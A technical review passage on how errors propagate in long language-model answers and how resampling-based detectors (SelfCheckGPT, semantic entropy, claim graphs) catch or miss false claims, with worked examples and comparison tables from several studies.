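Zhao's and Chakrabarti's results still disagree when claims the same distance apart in the text are compared. Zhao's checker split text finely and found about 60 claims after the first sentence of a biography, so neighbouring claims often came from the same sentence. Claude found roughly one claim per sentence in Chakrabarti's answers, so neighbouring claims there are about as far apart as claims four or five places apart in Zhao's data. At this distance, Chakrabarti found clear dependence, while Zhao found a correlation close to zero.

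The most likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues compared each claim with the average for its own answer, which removes differences between easy and hard subjects. Chakrabarti's use of mixed answers removes only some of those differences, so the relative risks are probably too high. Neither method accounts for hard subtopics within an answer, such as a politician's childhood, where false claims would cluster even if none of them caused another.

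### Errors that later claims rest on

The planted-error experiments differ from Zhao's mainly in the kind of early error. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the error was a wrong yes or no, which needed a false claim to support it. Zhao and colleagues instead falsified opening sentences using a prompt with instructions to make small errors in places, dates or minor career details without dramatically changing the overall meaning.

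In one of their examples, the falsified opening placed the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland. GPT-4o's next sentence contradicted the opening by saying that his show was on a station in Cleveland. The new version also left out his date of birth, which the original had got wrong, so in this case the false opening led to one fewer error.

The falsified sentence also came from the user's message, not the model's own answer, which may have made it easier to ignore. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors in either the user's message or the model's answer. On average, 14 models without a thinking stage reached the right result 64.5% less often when the error was in their own answer. Most of the problems were in arithmetic or mathematics. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes, including factual ones, as the user's, the models caught only 4.3%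 to 10.8%. The source of an error therefore seems to matter less when the model lacks the knowledge to correct it, as it often does with an obscure person.

Later errors also build on earlier ones in research agents, which search for sources and write reports over many steps. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) linked a later error to an earlier one if the earlier claim entailed it or if the agent had acted on the earlier claim. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came from the early part of the run. However, the agent might have got the later step wrong even without the first mistake.

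These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of early error. Sadi and colleagues selected answers in which at least one later claim built on the first wrong fact, so theirs is the closest test of consequential errors in factual text. They suggest that replacing the original fact with any other may stop the model from generating the details that built on it, which would explain why another wrong fact helped about as much as the correct one. This propagation would depend on what the first claim was about, not on whether it was true. Their experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of a fresh attempt.

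### Model size, thinking and the decline with length

It is still unclear whether larger models are more prone to propagation, but there is a plausible reason they might be. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined wrong short answers from 18 models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, and counted those in which the model had given the right answer a probability of at least 20%. The share rose with size, from 16% to 47%. A larger model's first error is thus more often one where the right answer also had a substantial probability, and choosing that answer might have led to a better continuation. The study covered only short answers, so it doesn't show what happens after the error. Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning even in large models, but not in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. Chakrabarti tested the same family only with thinking off, so those results may not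 apply to current reasoning models.

The clearest disagreement is about why answers get worse as they go on. Chakrabarti attributes the decline to models conditioning on their own errors, while Zhao and colleagues attribute it mainly to facts exhaustion. Chakrabarti's own figures fit exhaustion better. On the LongFact prompts, the fitted error rate for Qwen3 8B rose from 21% at the start of an answer to 42% at the end. Dependence between neighbouring claims could account for at most about 8 points of that 21-point rise. Nearly all of its effect would appear by the third claim, but Chakrabarti's plots for biographies show false claims becoming more common at a roughly steady rate throughout. Errors that affect claims further on, such as confusing two people, could still contribute. To measure their share, researchers would have to plant such errors in a model's own answers and compare the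 results with answers in which they had changed an unimportant detail.

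## Checking a claim by sampling the answer again

A resampling check looks for false claims without using an outside source. A program sends the same prompt to the model several more times and treats as suspect any claim in the original answer that the new answers don't support.

The method works because software usually picks each token partly at random. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) explain this in *SelfCheckGPT* with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability, because Messi's profession probably appeared many times in its training text. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the choice is close to arbitrary. Both completed sentences will sound equally confident, but if the model answers again, it will still call Messi a footballer and may give John Smith a different profession.

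*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines "confabulations" as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Asking the question again exposes such errors, but not a false claim that the model repeats every time.

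Invented references are a simple case. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues had models produce references, then asked the models repeatedly, in separate sessions, who wrote each one. The answers tended to agree if the work existed and to differ if it was invented.

### Scoring four claims against five samples

For a longer text, the procedure has four steps:

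1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims.
2. The model that wrote the answer responds to the same prompt m more times, with random sampling switched on.
3. A program scores each claim by how well the new answers support it.
4. The program flags every claim that scores below a chosen threshold.

In the third step, a small model trained for the task usually estimates how likely it is that an answer entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the answer is. If s is a claim and y₁, …, yₘ are the new answers, the claim's score is its average entailment:

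c(s) = (1/m) · Σ p_e(yⱼ, s).

Here p_e(yⱼ, s) is the estimated probability that answer yⱼ entails the claim. The score runs from 0 to 1.

This example checks four claims about Ingrid Tveitmoen, the invented marine biologist, against five new answers. The first three claims are true. The fourth is false, because she won the medal in 1978.

| Claim | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Score |
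|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was Norwegian | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| She taught in Bergen | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| She worked on cold-water corals | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| She won the Halvorsen Medal in 1974 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

A threshold of 0.3 flags only the medal date. A threshold of 0.5 also flags the claim about the corals, which is true but which three of the answers didn't mention. The AUROC is a perfect 1 because the false claim scores below every true one, but a user who chose 0.5 would still have wrongly flagged a true claim.

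How the program scores an answer that leaves out a claim, such as the one about corals, affects the accuracy of the check considerably. Entailment models also estimate the probability of a contradiction, p_c, and the remaining probability is "neutral". Suppose an answer that never mentions corals gets 0.02 for entailment and 0.02 for contradiction. Under the formula above, it counts heavily against the claim. If the program uses 1 − p_c instead, the answer scores 0.98 and counts in the claim's favour. A third option, p_e / (p_e + p_c), ignores the neutral part and gives 0.5.

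### SelfCheckGPT, LUQ and claim graphs

Manakul and colleagues' SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence by comparing it with 20 new answers. They tried five ways of making the comparison. The crudest counts how often each word occurs across all the answers and judges a sentence by its rarest word. Two others measure how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each new answer, or generate multiple-choice questions and check whether their answers change. The two best methods either use an entailment model to estimate whether the new answers contradict the sentence, ignoring the model's neutral category, or ask ChatGPT whether each new answer supports the sentence. For ChatGPT's replies, "yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the average is the sentence's suspicion score.

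LUQ, which Caiqi Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, also compares each sentence with the full text of each new answer, using the third formula, p_e / (p_e + p_c). One variant, LUQ-atomic, scores atomic claims. Another, LUQ-pair, compares each sentence only with the most similar sentence in each new answer, because entailment models can perform poorly on long texts.

Claim graphs, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, use more of the information in the samples. A language model splits every answer into claims and merges the lists, so that each distinct claim appears once. The program then draws a line between a claim and each answer that entails it. Counting a claim's lines gives essentially the same score as the simple average. The graph also allows measures that depend on which answers contain the claim. One of these is closeness, which for m answers and n distinct claims is

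closeness = (m + 2(n − 1)) / (sum of the claim's distances to all answers and other claims).

Suppose five answers contain ten distinct claims, one of which, her nationality, appears in all five. That claim is one step from each answer and two steps from each of the other nine claims, so its distances add up to 23 and its closeness is 23/23, or 1. Two other claims each appear in only one answer. If the first claim's answer also contains eight of the other nine claims, its distances add up to 33 and its closeness is 0.70. If the second claim's answer contains only five of the others, its distances add up to 39 and its closeness is 0.59. A simple count would give both claims 1/5, but closeness is higher for the claim that appears alongside more of the others.

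### SelfCheckGPT on 238 passages

To test SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Of these, 27% were accurate, 33% contained some false information, and 40% were entirely made up.

The reported scores are AUC-PR, a detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing gets a score equal to the share of the data that the detector is looking for. Since 73% of the sentences contained errors, guessing scores 73 out of 100 at finding them.

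| Task | Guessing | Best measure from GPT-3's token probabilities | SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | SelfCheckGPT, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find sentences with any error | 73.0 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
| Find accurate sentences | 27.0 | 54.0 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| Find entirely made-up sentences, leaving out passages that were made up throughout | 29.7 | 38.9 | 45.2 | 53.2 |

Guessing would score about 73 on the first task, so the 93.4 is less impressive than it looks. SelfCheckGPT closes about 76% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score on that task, 55% on the second, and 33% on the third. The third task is closest to what a user of a current model needs, since most of its answers are partly right. It is also strict, because it counts flagging a sentence with a minor error as a mistake.

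Sentences are a coarse unit for this. In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) instead scored single facts, each written as a triple such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). They had GPT-4o label 5,488 facts from the same GPT-3 passages against Wikipedia. Asking a language model whether each new answer supported the fact gave an AUC-PR of 93.4, compared with 65.8 for guessing. Giving each fact its sentence's SelfCheckGPT score gave 86.2. Even counting how many of the new answers contained exactly the same triple gave 88.0.

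Sawczyn and colleagues also built a second test set, which covers many kinds of questions and has errors in only about 22% of its sentences. On this set, their best variant, the exact-match count, scored 48.5 and SelfCheckGPT scored 46.9. Most of the drop from scores in the nineties comes from the lower share of false sentences, but both methods closed only about a third of the gap between random guessing and a perfect score. The exact-match count had been the weakest variant on the GPT-3 passages, so a user with no labelled data would have had trouble choosing between the variants.

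### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues measure how widely the answers to a question spread over different meanings. The program puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and six of the answers mean 1978, three mean 1974 and one means 1971. Then

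SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with all different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30.

The entropy is calculated from the sampled answers, so it doesn't depend on which answer appeared in the original text. It is 0.90 whether the biography said 1978, as six of the samples did, or 1971, as only one did. An entailment score would be about 0.6 for 1978 and 0.1 for 1971.

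The program can also group answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of a British satellite television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in two others, the program treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the Oxford group that developed the method, gives an example of the opposite error, in which the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about what encephalitis inflames.

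On short questions, the method had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.69.

Long texts need an extra step, because a model that rewrites the next sentence of a biography may describe the person's family one time and profession the next, whether or not it knows about either. For each claim, Farquhar and colleagues therefore have a language model write six questions that the claim might answer. The original model answers each question three times. For each question, the program computes the semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, then averages the results over the six questions. If more than half the answers to a question contain phrases such as "unknown" or "not available", the program assigns the maximum uncertainty.

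The researchers tested this on FactualBio, a set of biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. They labelled 150 claims by hand and found 45 of them false. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each was likely to be true. It also had a higher AUROC than a stronger alternative, in which GPT-4 saw the new answers before judging the original one. However, discarding the most suspect 20% of claims left a slightly more accurate set under the alternative. With only 45 false claims, from biographies of 21 people, such small differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

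Farquhar and colleagues say that most errors came from poorly aimed questions. Their prompt has another weakness if false claims lead to later ones. When the model answers a question about a claim, its input still contains the part of the biography before that claim. An earlier false sentence that led to the claim can lead to the same answer again, and the entropy will then be low. Resampling the whole answer avoids this because each new answer starts without the original's mistakes.

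### Five models, ten samples and three ways to score a claim

Most studies compare a new method with one or two others. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares all these families of methods on the same answers. The study used five models, the 500 biography prompts from FActScore, and 400 new prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model answered every prompt once and then ten more times. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and labelled each claim by comparing it with the subject's Wikipedia article.

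These are the AUROCs of the best method in each family:

| Model | People: claim against answers | People: claim graph | People: questions | Other subjects: claim against answers | Other subjects: claim graph | Other subjects: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.644 | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.557 |
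| GPT-4o mini | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.623 | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.582 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.618 | 0.703 | 0.704 | 0.555 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.578 |

Claim graphs have a higher AUROC than the simple design, which compares each claim with whole answers, in eight of the ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.01. The table also shows the best of five graph measures, chosen after the results were in. The simple design had the highest AUC-PR in all ten comparisons.

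The graph's small gain is unsurprising because its most basic measure, the number of answers that contain a claim, is the same as the simple score, and the other measures mostly refine that count. A claim that appears in nine of ten answers will score well on nearly any of these measures.

The question method does badly for a different reason. A claim such as "Katherine Ryan was an actor" doesn't make a good question. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, since she is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so a model may give a different correct answer each time. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. A longer sentence listing all her professions would make a better question, and in most cases the method worked better on sentences than on claims.

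This contradicts the results of Farquhar and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Their 21 biographies contained about 7 claims each, while those of Bouchard and colleagues contained 22 to 24 in texts of roughly similar length, so Farquhar's claims were broader and easier to turn into questions. Farquhar and colleagues also asked six questions per claim, whereas Bouchard and colleagues asked one. The comparison is therefore evidence against using questions with very small claims, and less clear evidence against semantic entropy itself.

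Among the simple scores, entailment beat both alternatives for every model on both sets of prompts. On biographies, its AUROC was 0.06 to 0.09 higher than the contradiction score's. So it helps to count an omission against a claim, even though this penalises true claims like the one about corals. It probably helps because a model tends to repeat facts it has learned well, while a detail it made up once is usually missing from the other answers rather than contradicted by them.

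Asking the model how likely each claim was to be correct gave AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.69 on biographies, about the same as the question method, which needs many more calls to the model.

All the detectors that compare claims with whole answers did worse on scientific and geographical subjects than on people. Bouchard and colleagues chose the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles in each category, so obscurity can't explain this. Perhaps more of the errors on those subjects recur across samples. The labels could also be at fault, since the grader marks a true claim as false if the article doesn't mention it, and a model may repeat such a claim in every sample. GPT-4o regraded a sample of claims and agreed with Gemini on 89% to 92% of them, but it used the same articles, so this agreement doesn't rule out the labelling problem.

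Bouchard and colleagues also averaged the simple scores of the claims in each answer to see whether this would identify the less accurate answers. The average's correlation with actual accuracy was 0.56 to 0.73 on biographies but only 0.09 to 0.50 on the other subjects, where a version of the question method did better, at 0.37 to 0.61. A score that helps pick out doubtful claims within an answer can therefore still be a poor guide to which answer to trust.

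Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro reason before they answer, and the check worked about as well on them as on the other three models. The study didn't include dedicated reasoning models such as o3.

### Why whole sentences are harder to score

Scoring sentences instead of claims lowered the best AUROC for every model, to between 0.65 and 0.72 on biographies and between 0.57 and 0.67 on the other subjects. A sentence contained about five claims on average, and a resampled answer entails the sentence only if it supports every claim in it.

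Suppose each true claim appears in 80% of new answers and each invented one in 20%, independently of the others. With five answers, a true claim is supported by four on average and an invented claim by one, so the two are easy to tell apart. A sentence with five true claims gets full support from only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of answers, and this falls to 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 8%, if one of the claims is invented. Out of five answers, that is an average of 1.6 against 0.4, and about 14% of the time none of the five will fully support a sentence that is entirely true.

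LUQ-pair, which matches each sentence with its closest counterpart, didn't solve this. It scored lower than comparison with whole answers for all five models on biographies, but slightly higher for three of the five on the other subjects. One answer may take three sentences to say what another says in one, and then none of the three supports the whole sentence.

Some of the difference may come from the labels. GPT-4o and Gemini agreed on only 82% to 85% of sentences, compared with about 90% of claims, and inconsistent labels make any detector look worse.

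### What filtering gains and what it loses

A program can use the scores to edit an answer as well as to flag doubtful parts. It drops the claims that score below a threshold, and a language model writes a new text from the rest. Bouchard and colleagues tried this at a range of thresholds. When they dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

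They did not separately measure how much correct information this removed, but their figures allow an estimate. The biographies had about 22 claims each:

| | All claims | Higher-scoring half | Dropped half |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 15.8 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| False | 6.0 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Share true | 72% | 90% | 55% |

Filtering removes more than four fifths of the false claims, but also well over a third of the true ones. More than half of the claims it removes are true. It also lowers the biographies' F1@K, which combines precision with recall of K true claims, from 0.75 to 0.64 at K = 20. Filtering makes sense for a reference work, where a wrong date is a serious error, but less sense for a first draft that someone will check anyway. A lower threshold would keep more claims, both true and false.

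Claim graphs score every distinct claim in all the samples, which in the biographies came to about three times as many as in the original answer. The rewritten text can therefore include well-supported facts that the original left out, an advantage that AUROC doesn't measure.

Setting the threshold requires some labelled examples, but they needn't come from the same subject. When Bouchard and colleagues tuned a threshold for the simple score on Llama 4's biographies, it worked nearly as well on the model's other answers, and a threshold tuned on those answers worked nearly as well on the biographies. On biographies, the entailment scores differed from the actual share of true claims by 10 to 15 percentage points on average, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a claim has a 70% chance of being true.

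Bouchard and colleagues also warn that filtered text may sound more confident than the original, because filtering removes the doubtful parts instead of flagging them. Their software therefore returns the original answer and all the scores along with the filtered text.

Correcting the flagged claims would preserve more of the content, but flagging a claim doesn't supply the right answer. Sawczyn and colleagues had GPT-4o revise the GPT-3 passages without looking anything up. With no hints, 23% of the sentences in its revisions were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised this to 25%. A list of suspect facts raised it to 31%, though 64% of the sentences were still wrong. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds for both lists on the same passages.

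### The number of model calls

The three families differ far more in cost than in accuracy. For a biography with 23 claims and five new answers, the formulas that Bouchard and colleagues give work out as follows:

| Design | Extra calls to a language model | Entailment comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole answers | 6 | 115 |
| Claim graph | 16 | about 345 |
| One question per claim, six answers each | 162 | 115 |

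The simple design needs five calls to generate the new answers and one to split the original into claims. The graph design also has to split each new answer into claims and merge the lists. In the question design, the number of calls grows with the number of claims, because each claim needs its own question and set of answers. Rewriting the text after filtering adds one more call to any of these designs. The entailment comparisons take relatively little compute because a small model does them.

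The version of SelfCheckGPT that asks ChatGPT to compare each sentence with each new answer needs about 160 calls for a typical passage of eight sentences and 20 samples. The version that uses an entailment model did almost as well, and Manakul and colleagues suggest that it may be more practical.

Five samples seem to be enough. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, going from one sample to three raised the AUROC of the simple design by 0.05 to 0.07, and going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. Manakul and colleagues found that four samples ranked whole passages nearly as well as 20 did (the correlation with human judgments was 0.76, compared with 0.78). OATML estimates that semantic entropy on a short question takes roughly ten times as much computing as a plain answer.

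### Results on small models

Resampling did worse in the *HalluScan* benchmark (Cherif, 2026), which tested six detectors on 600 short answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from each of three sets. A detector based on how many claims five samples had in common reached an AUROC of 0.638 over all the answers, compared with 0.688 for having the model rate its own confidence.

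Semantic entropy scored 0.527, and only after Cherif reversed its scores. Without the reversal, it did slightly worse than guessing, because the small models gave more varied answers when they were right than when they were wrong. Cherif attributes this to the models converging on common misconceptions. One of the three sets, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that people often get wrong because of such misconceptions, so it is an especially hard test for a method that treats agreement as a sign of truth. Reversing the scores doesn't help users, because they would need to know the right answers to tell that the scores need reversing.

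The overall figures are hard to interpret because error rates differed so much between the three question sets. The models' answers were wrong 93% of the time on TruthfulQA, 74% on general questions, and only 2.5% on multiple-choice science questions. A detector that ranked answers only by the error rate of their question set would have an AUROC of about 0.91 over all 600 answers, far above any of the six. Cherif's ranking also reverses if each combination of model and question set counts equally, with agreement between samples scoring 0.686 and self-rated confidence 0.627. But that average gives a lot of weight to the multiple-choice questions, where agreement scored 0.93 based on only five wrong answers.

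Cherif's results are a reason to test a resampling check on the model and kind of question it will be used for. They are weak evidence about biographies by larger models, for which Bouchard and colleagues provide much more direct evidence. In their results, the best detector for each model ranked a false claim as more suspect than a true one between 73% and 80% of the time. That is good enough to decide which claims to look up first, but it still means that about a quarter of these comparisons are wrong.

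## False claims that repeat across samples

A resampling check measures how consistently a model gives an answer, not whether the answer is true. Suppose Ingrid Tveitmoen, the invented marine biologist, shares her name with a more famous skier, and the model has merged the two. The claim that Tveitmoen won an Olympic medal appears in the model's biography of her and in all five new answers. It gets an entailment score near 1 and a semantic entropy near 0, just like the true claim that she was Norwegian. A common misconception has the same effect, because the wrong answer appears many times in the training data. Taking more samples only gives a better estimate of how often the model makes the claim.

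Sebastian Farquhar, the lead developer of semantic entropy for long answers, acknowledged in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* that "if an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless argue that arbitrary errors are a major category. Semantic entropy still beat the alternatives in their tests, which counted consistent errors too. But those tests used models from 2023, and the mix of errors seems to change as models improve.

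### How often models repeat an error

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model gives every time. They took the model's most probable answer, sampled 15 more with fairly little randomness, and required all 16 to mean the same thing. This test is strict, because if each sample has a 95% chance of repeating a wrong answer, all 15 will do so only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). The low randomness makes it less strict by making agreement more likely.

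Nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered trivia and science questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes, but resampling would miss a larger share of them.

Tan and colleagues leave the cause open, suggesting either misconceptions in the training text or the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Liu's *The Alignment Tax* (2026) provides evidence that the later training matters. On 28.5% of questions from TruthfulQA, the set about popular misconceptions, ten answers from the chat version of Qwen3 14B all had the same meaning, compared with 1.0% for the base version. Some of those unanimous answers were right, so these percentages aren't error rates. But a sampling check gives all questions with unanimous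 answers the same score, so it can't rank them, and its AUROC on them is 0.5. The probabilities of the tokens within a single answer still gave a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.603.

Misconceptions are an extreme case of errors that repeat across samples. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the prompts and found that most errors persisted on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, far more of the errors looked like random guesses. Wiki-FACTOR, a test built from Wikipedia text, fell in between. Invented dates and prizes in a biography are probably closer to guesses than to misconceptions, which may be why resampling catches errors in biographies fairly well.

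Diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it token by token, can also repeat errors across samples. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) gives the example of a model that gave the same wrong answer each time it was asked which sport Masahito Noto plays. In that study, such errors were harder to detect than those that changed between samples, even with a signal taken from the steps of a single run.

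### Four kinds of detector

To see whether other detectors do better, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model. The wrong answers were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. These are the AUROCs averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and both sets of questions:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
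| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The study's design largely explains the result for semantic entropy. The researchers selected wrong answers on which all the samples agreed, while samples for correct answers sometimes differ, so the errors looked slightly more reliable than the correct answers. The other three detectors don't compare samples, so their declines suggest that self-consistent errors also resemble correct answers in the model's token probabilities and internal activity. The classifier did best, but it needs labelled examples for training. The figures in the table are for classifiers trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

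### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A model can also repeat a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They put the same questions in a longer prompt, for example after a message from a child asking for help with a school project. Roughly 2% to 20% of the answers were then wrong, depending on the model, questions and prompt.

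Between 10% and 40% of those wrong answers scored above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, so a detector using that threshold would have accepted them. One model said Scholastic when asked plainly who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but later named J.K. Rowling as the publisher, with a probability of 0.99 and almost no semantic entropy. Another said that Miley Cyrus wrote "The Climb", which she sang but did not write. The researchers tried three uncertainty measures as filters, and counting the model's different answers let through the most errors.

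At least two of the six confident errors that Simhi and colleagues print are defensible answers. They marked "species richness" wrong as the term for the number of species in an area, where the reference answer was "biodiversity". They also marked Molly Parker wrong as the actor who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, though she played that role in the 2018 series. The real share of confident errors may therefore be lower than 10% to 40%.

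Resampling the long prompt would miss the Rowling error, but asking the plain question would expose it. Changing the prompt is less useful against misconceptions, because models tend to repeat them even when the prompt changes.

### Sorting errors by consistency and confidence

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, classifies errors by whether the answer repeats across samples and whether the model gives its tokens a high probability. The name comes from the initials of the four types. The table shows which detectors should be able to catch each one:

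| | Answer varies | Answer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | Drift: resampling or a second model | Entrenched: only a second model |
| **Low token probability** | Confabulation: resampling, token probabilities or a second model | Knotted: token probabilities or a second model |

Chauhan tested this on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 short questions from each of four sets. One set, PopQA, includes 115 questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get few views. For these, confabulation was the most common type, at 38% to 50%, but repeated answers made up 41% to 50%. Chauhan's explanation is that a model asked for an obscure person's occupation sometimes defaults to a common answer such as "politician" and gives it every time.

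These percentages seem to include questions that the models answered correctly, not just errors, because the three popularity groups add up to 499 of the 500 questions. An "entrenched" answer about a famous person may be right.

All these results are for short answers. Chauhan suggests, but did not test, classifying each claim in a longer text separately, since one biography could contain both an entrenched misconception and several confabulated dates. This would require matching claims across differently worded samples and deciding which tokens express each claim.

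### Checks by a second model

A second model can catch a repeated error if it doesn't make the same error itself. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the question and the first model's answer, then trained a classifier on the second model's internal activity. Combining this classifier's score with that of the first model's classifier raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83. The method requires only one pass through the second model and no new answers.

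Much of the gain may come from the second model's greater knowledge. In a test on answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the first model's classifier scored 0.825. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised the score to 0.879, but the 70B model's classifier scored 0.874 on its own. Adding Llama 3.2 3B, which is smaller than the model being checked, still raised the score from 0.825 to 0.845, so a different model can help even without greater knowledge.

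Having a second model judge answers directly isn't always better than resampling. Chauhan found that on PopQA, the best judge beat the best consistency measure for Llama 3 8B's answers (0.77 against 0.67), but did slightly worse for GPT-4o's (0.74 against 0.77) and Gemini's (0.73 against 0.79). Combining the two could help, because they can catch different errors.

How often two models share an error depends on how one counts. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The two results are compatible because the second figure leaves out models that answered correctly, and multiple-choice questions have few wrong options.

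Shared errors also limit the accuracy of majority voting. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote didn't always select that answer. Some of the shortfall may simply be due to weaker models outvoting the best one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer, and when they were individually more accurate. Using a checker from another developer should help, but the benefit may shrink as models improve.

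A second model also can't help when neither model has the information. Chauhan tested three models on questions that have no answer, and they invented one 88% to 93% of the time. No resampling, token-probability or second-model check had an AUROC above 0.59. Questions about obscure people can pose a similar problem, although a search may find a source that neither model has learned.

### False claims that follow other false claims

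In long answers, an earlier error can also affect how well a detector works. Chakrabarti calculated semantic entropy for false claims in answers from four Qwen3 models, and compared the first false claim in a run with those that directly followed another false claim:

| Model | Entropy of first false claim | Entropy of followers | Followers per first claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 6.0 |
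| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 2.2 |

Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for first false claims, so a detector that flags high entropy would flag them less often. They outnumbered first false claims by almost four to one (10,900 to 2,858). Much of that imbalance comes from the smallest model, because most of its claims are false and so most of its false claims follow another.

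Chakrabarti concludes that detectors based on a model's own uncertainty cannot detect errors that grow out of earlier ones. This is plausible for checks that keep the earlier text in the model's input. Suppose a model falsely writes in 30% of its answers that a composer studied in Vienna, and names the same Viennese teacher in 95% of those answers. A check that keeps the sentence about Vienna and regenerates only the next one will find 95% agreement about the teacher. A check that regenerates the whole answer will find that teacher in only 28.5% of the new answers (0.30 × 0.95), unless other answers also mention him. *IUQ* points out that long answers rarely contradict themselves, even when the model gives conflicting answers to a direct question about the same detail.

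But Chakrabarti's experiment didn't test this kind of check. It compared each claim with 25 complete answers to the original prompt, which didn't have to contain the first error. The lower entropy may instead come from the scoring. An entailment model labelled each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither, and the program calculated the entropy of those labels. The entropy is 0.17 if 24 answers support a claim and one is neutral, but also if 24 are neutral and only one supports it. The average for followers in Qwen3 8B is also 0.17.

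An average entailment score would be about 0.96 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. If followers are often details that other answers never mention, such as the name of an invented teacher, an entailment check could catch them even though their entropy is low. Chakrabarti doesn't report how the labels were distributed, so it isn't clear how many followers are of this kind.

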